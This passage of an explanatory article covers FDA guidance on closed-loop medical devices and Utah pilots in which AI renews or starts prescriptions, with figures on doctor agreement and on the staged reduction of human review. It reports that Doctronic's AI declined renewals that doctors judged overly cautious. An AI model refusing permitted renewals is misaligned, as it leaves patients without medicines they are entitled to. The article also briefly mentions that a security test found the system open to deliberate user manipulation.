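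### What FDA asks of devices that adjust treatment

The closed-loop guidance makes recommendations, and a manufacturer can use another approach if it meets the legal requirements. Some recommendations concern harm that can occur while the device works as designed. A device that keeps a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug can hide internal bleeding, like the industrial pump that hides a growing leak. FDA recommends that such devices display current and past doses, and warn the user if delivery stays at its maximum longer than expected without reaching the target.

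Two automatic devices can also interfere with each other. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so a device that deepens anaesthesia can cause another device to give more of a drug that raises blood pressure. Manufacturers should therefore test these devices together if clinicians may use them together.

FDA also recognises that people's behaviour around automation is hard to predict, so it advises manufacturers to record, during clinical studies, how users respond when faults occur and fallback modes start. A device that passes its laboratory tests can still fail in use, for example if patients have learned to sleep through its alarm.

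A safe device can become unsafe when something it relies on changes. The FDA wants manufacturers to have a process for detecting changes to third-party components, and to check afterwards whether the device still meets its specifications.

Manufacturers of devices with learned algorithms may also want to make changes themselves, such as retraining an algorithm on data from new patients. The closed-loop guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan describes changes the manufacturer intends to make later, and changes consistent with it need no new application.

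For a glucose predictor, a plan might allow retraining if the new version performs at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test patients. The manufacturer could also release each version to a small group first, as CrowdStrike now does with its rules. Tandem's faulty app reached more than 85,000 devices in about a month.

### AI that renews prescriptions

An automated insulin pump changes doses throughout the day without human approval, but software that handles whole prescriptions is much more restricted. Utah is running pilots in which AI may renew prescriptions and, in one case, start new ones. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

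Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) and the state's own documents describe five pilots:

| Company | What its AI may do | What a clinician must review beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | Every renewal in the first phase, which covers at least 250 prescriptions in each drug group |
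| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants | The first 250 requests |
| August AI | Renew drugs for adults with stable long-term conditions | Every renewal at first |
| Nolla Health | Start and renew eight acne treatments applied to the skin | Prescriptions for the first 100 patients |
| Expect Fitness | Write exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems | Every plan at first |

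Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months into the programme. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had described the pilot as working "without physician involvement", which is its intended final stage. Nolla and August AI, whose pilots the state announced in October 2026, also start with prior review.

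None of the prescribing pilots covers controlled substances, and the three renewal pilots cannot change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Nolla's acne treatments fit this rule well, since their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's original list fitted it less well because it included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. The state later removed both drugs.

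Each pilot also requires the AI to hand over to a person in certain situations. For Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a request for a human.

These *hard stops* are limit checks, and many of them depend on what the patient reports. A woman who doesn't know she is pregnant will answer "no", which is plausible but wrong, like a falsely low glucose reading. A second source of information can reveal some of these errors. August AI compares each request with data from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office considered whether Doctronic should also need access to the patient's existing health record.

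### What the doctors' agreement shows

Fierce Healthcare reports results from Doctronic's first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages come to roughly this:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The first doctor agreed with 655 of them and wanted more information about the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those, which left about 22 that neither doctor found appropriate.
- The AI declined 280 renewals and passed them to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 193 of these decisions and considered 87 overly cautious.

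Doctronic's figure of 97% approval by at least one doctor is generous, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned and so could only raise the figure. The approval rate among the first doctors was 91%, well below the 98% that Legion needs to advance.

The 87 cautious refusals could also harm patients, because someone who can't renew a blood-pressure drug may go without it. Refusing a renewal, like stopping an insulin pump, isn't automatically safe. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals, but this could also add to the 22 doubtful approvals.

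The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, a doctor reading its notes would probably miss it too. The state has begun an independent review.

High agreement can also mean that the doctors have stopped checking. The FDA warns of automation bias, which is believing automated information without verifying it, and of complacency, which is monitoring a technology less closely because one trusts it. A doctor who reads hundreds of sound recommendations is in a similar position to the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Doctors may well be more careful than those testers, but an agreement rate cannot show whether they are. A pilot study could measure how carefully doctors check by including some recommendations known to be wrong, such as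 a drug that interacts badly with another the patient takes, and counting how many the doctors reject.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctors were authorising every renewal during that time, so this is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. An outside security test found weaknesses that a user could exploit by deliberately manipulating the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

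The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. In April it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This addressed the immediate risk well, but the pilot is designed to end that review, and the board was concerned about what would replace it.

### When the review comes afterwards

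Nolla's pilot reduces human review in stages. After the first 100 patients, the AI sends out prescriptions for the next 400 on its own, and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops.

A hundred patients is too few to reliably detect rare errors. An AI that missed a hard stop in 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of no misses in the first 100. With 250 patients, the chance would fall to 8%.

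Monthly checks are even slower. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions each month and one of them is seriously wrong. A doctor who checks 10% has a 1 in 10 chance of seeing it, so finding the first such error would take ten months on average. A patient who gets a rash from an acne cream can stop using it long before then. But the same schedule would be unsuitable for a drug like flecainide, which can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

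Each prescription will still carry a doctor's name, and patients can still sue for malpractice, so in the later phases a doctor may be responsible for a decision that nobody reviewed. The pharmacist will then be the only professional who handles every prescription before the patient gets the drug, and can refer it to a doctor at the company. The Utah office says it designs its renewal pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. But a pharmacist who is used to prescriptions that a doctor has already considered may need to check these more closely, which a busy pharmacy may not have time to do.
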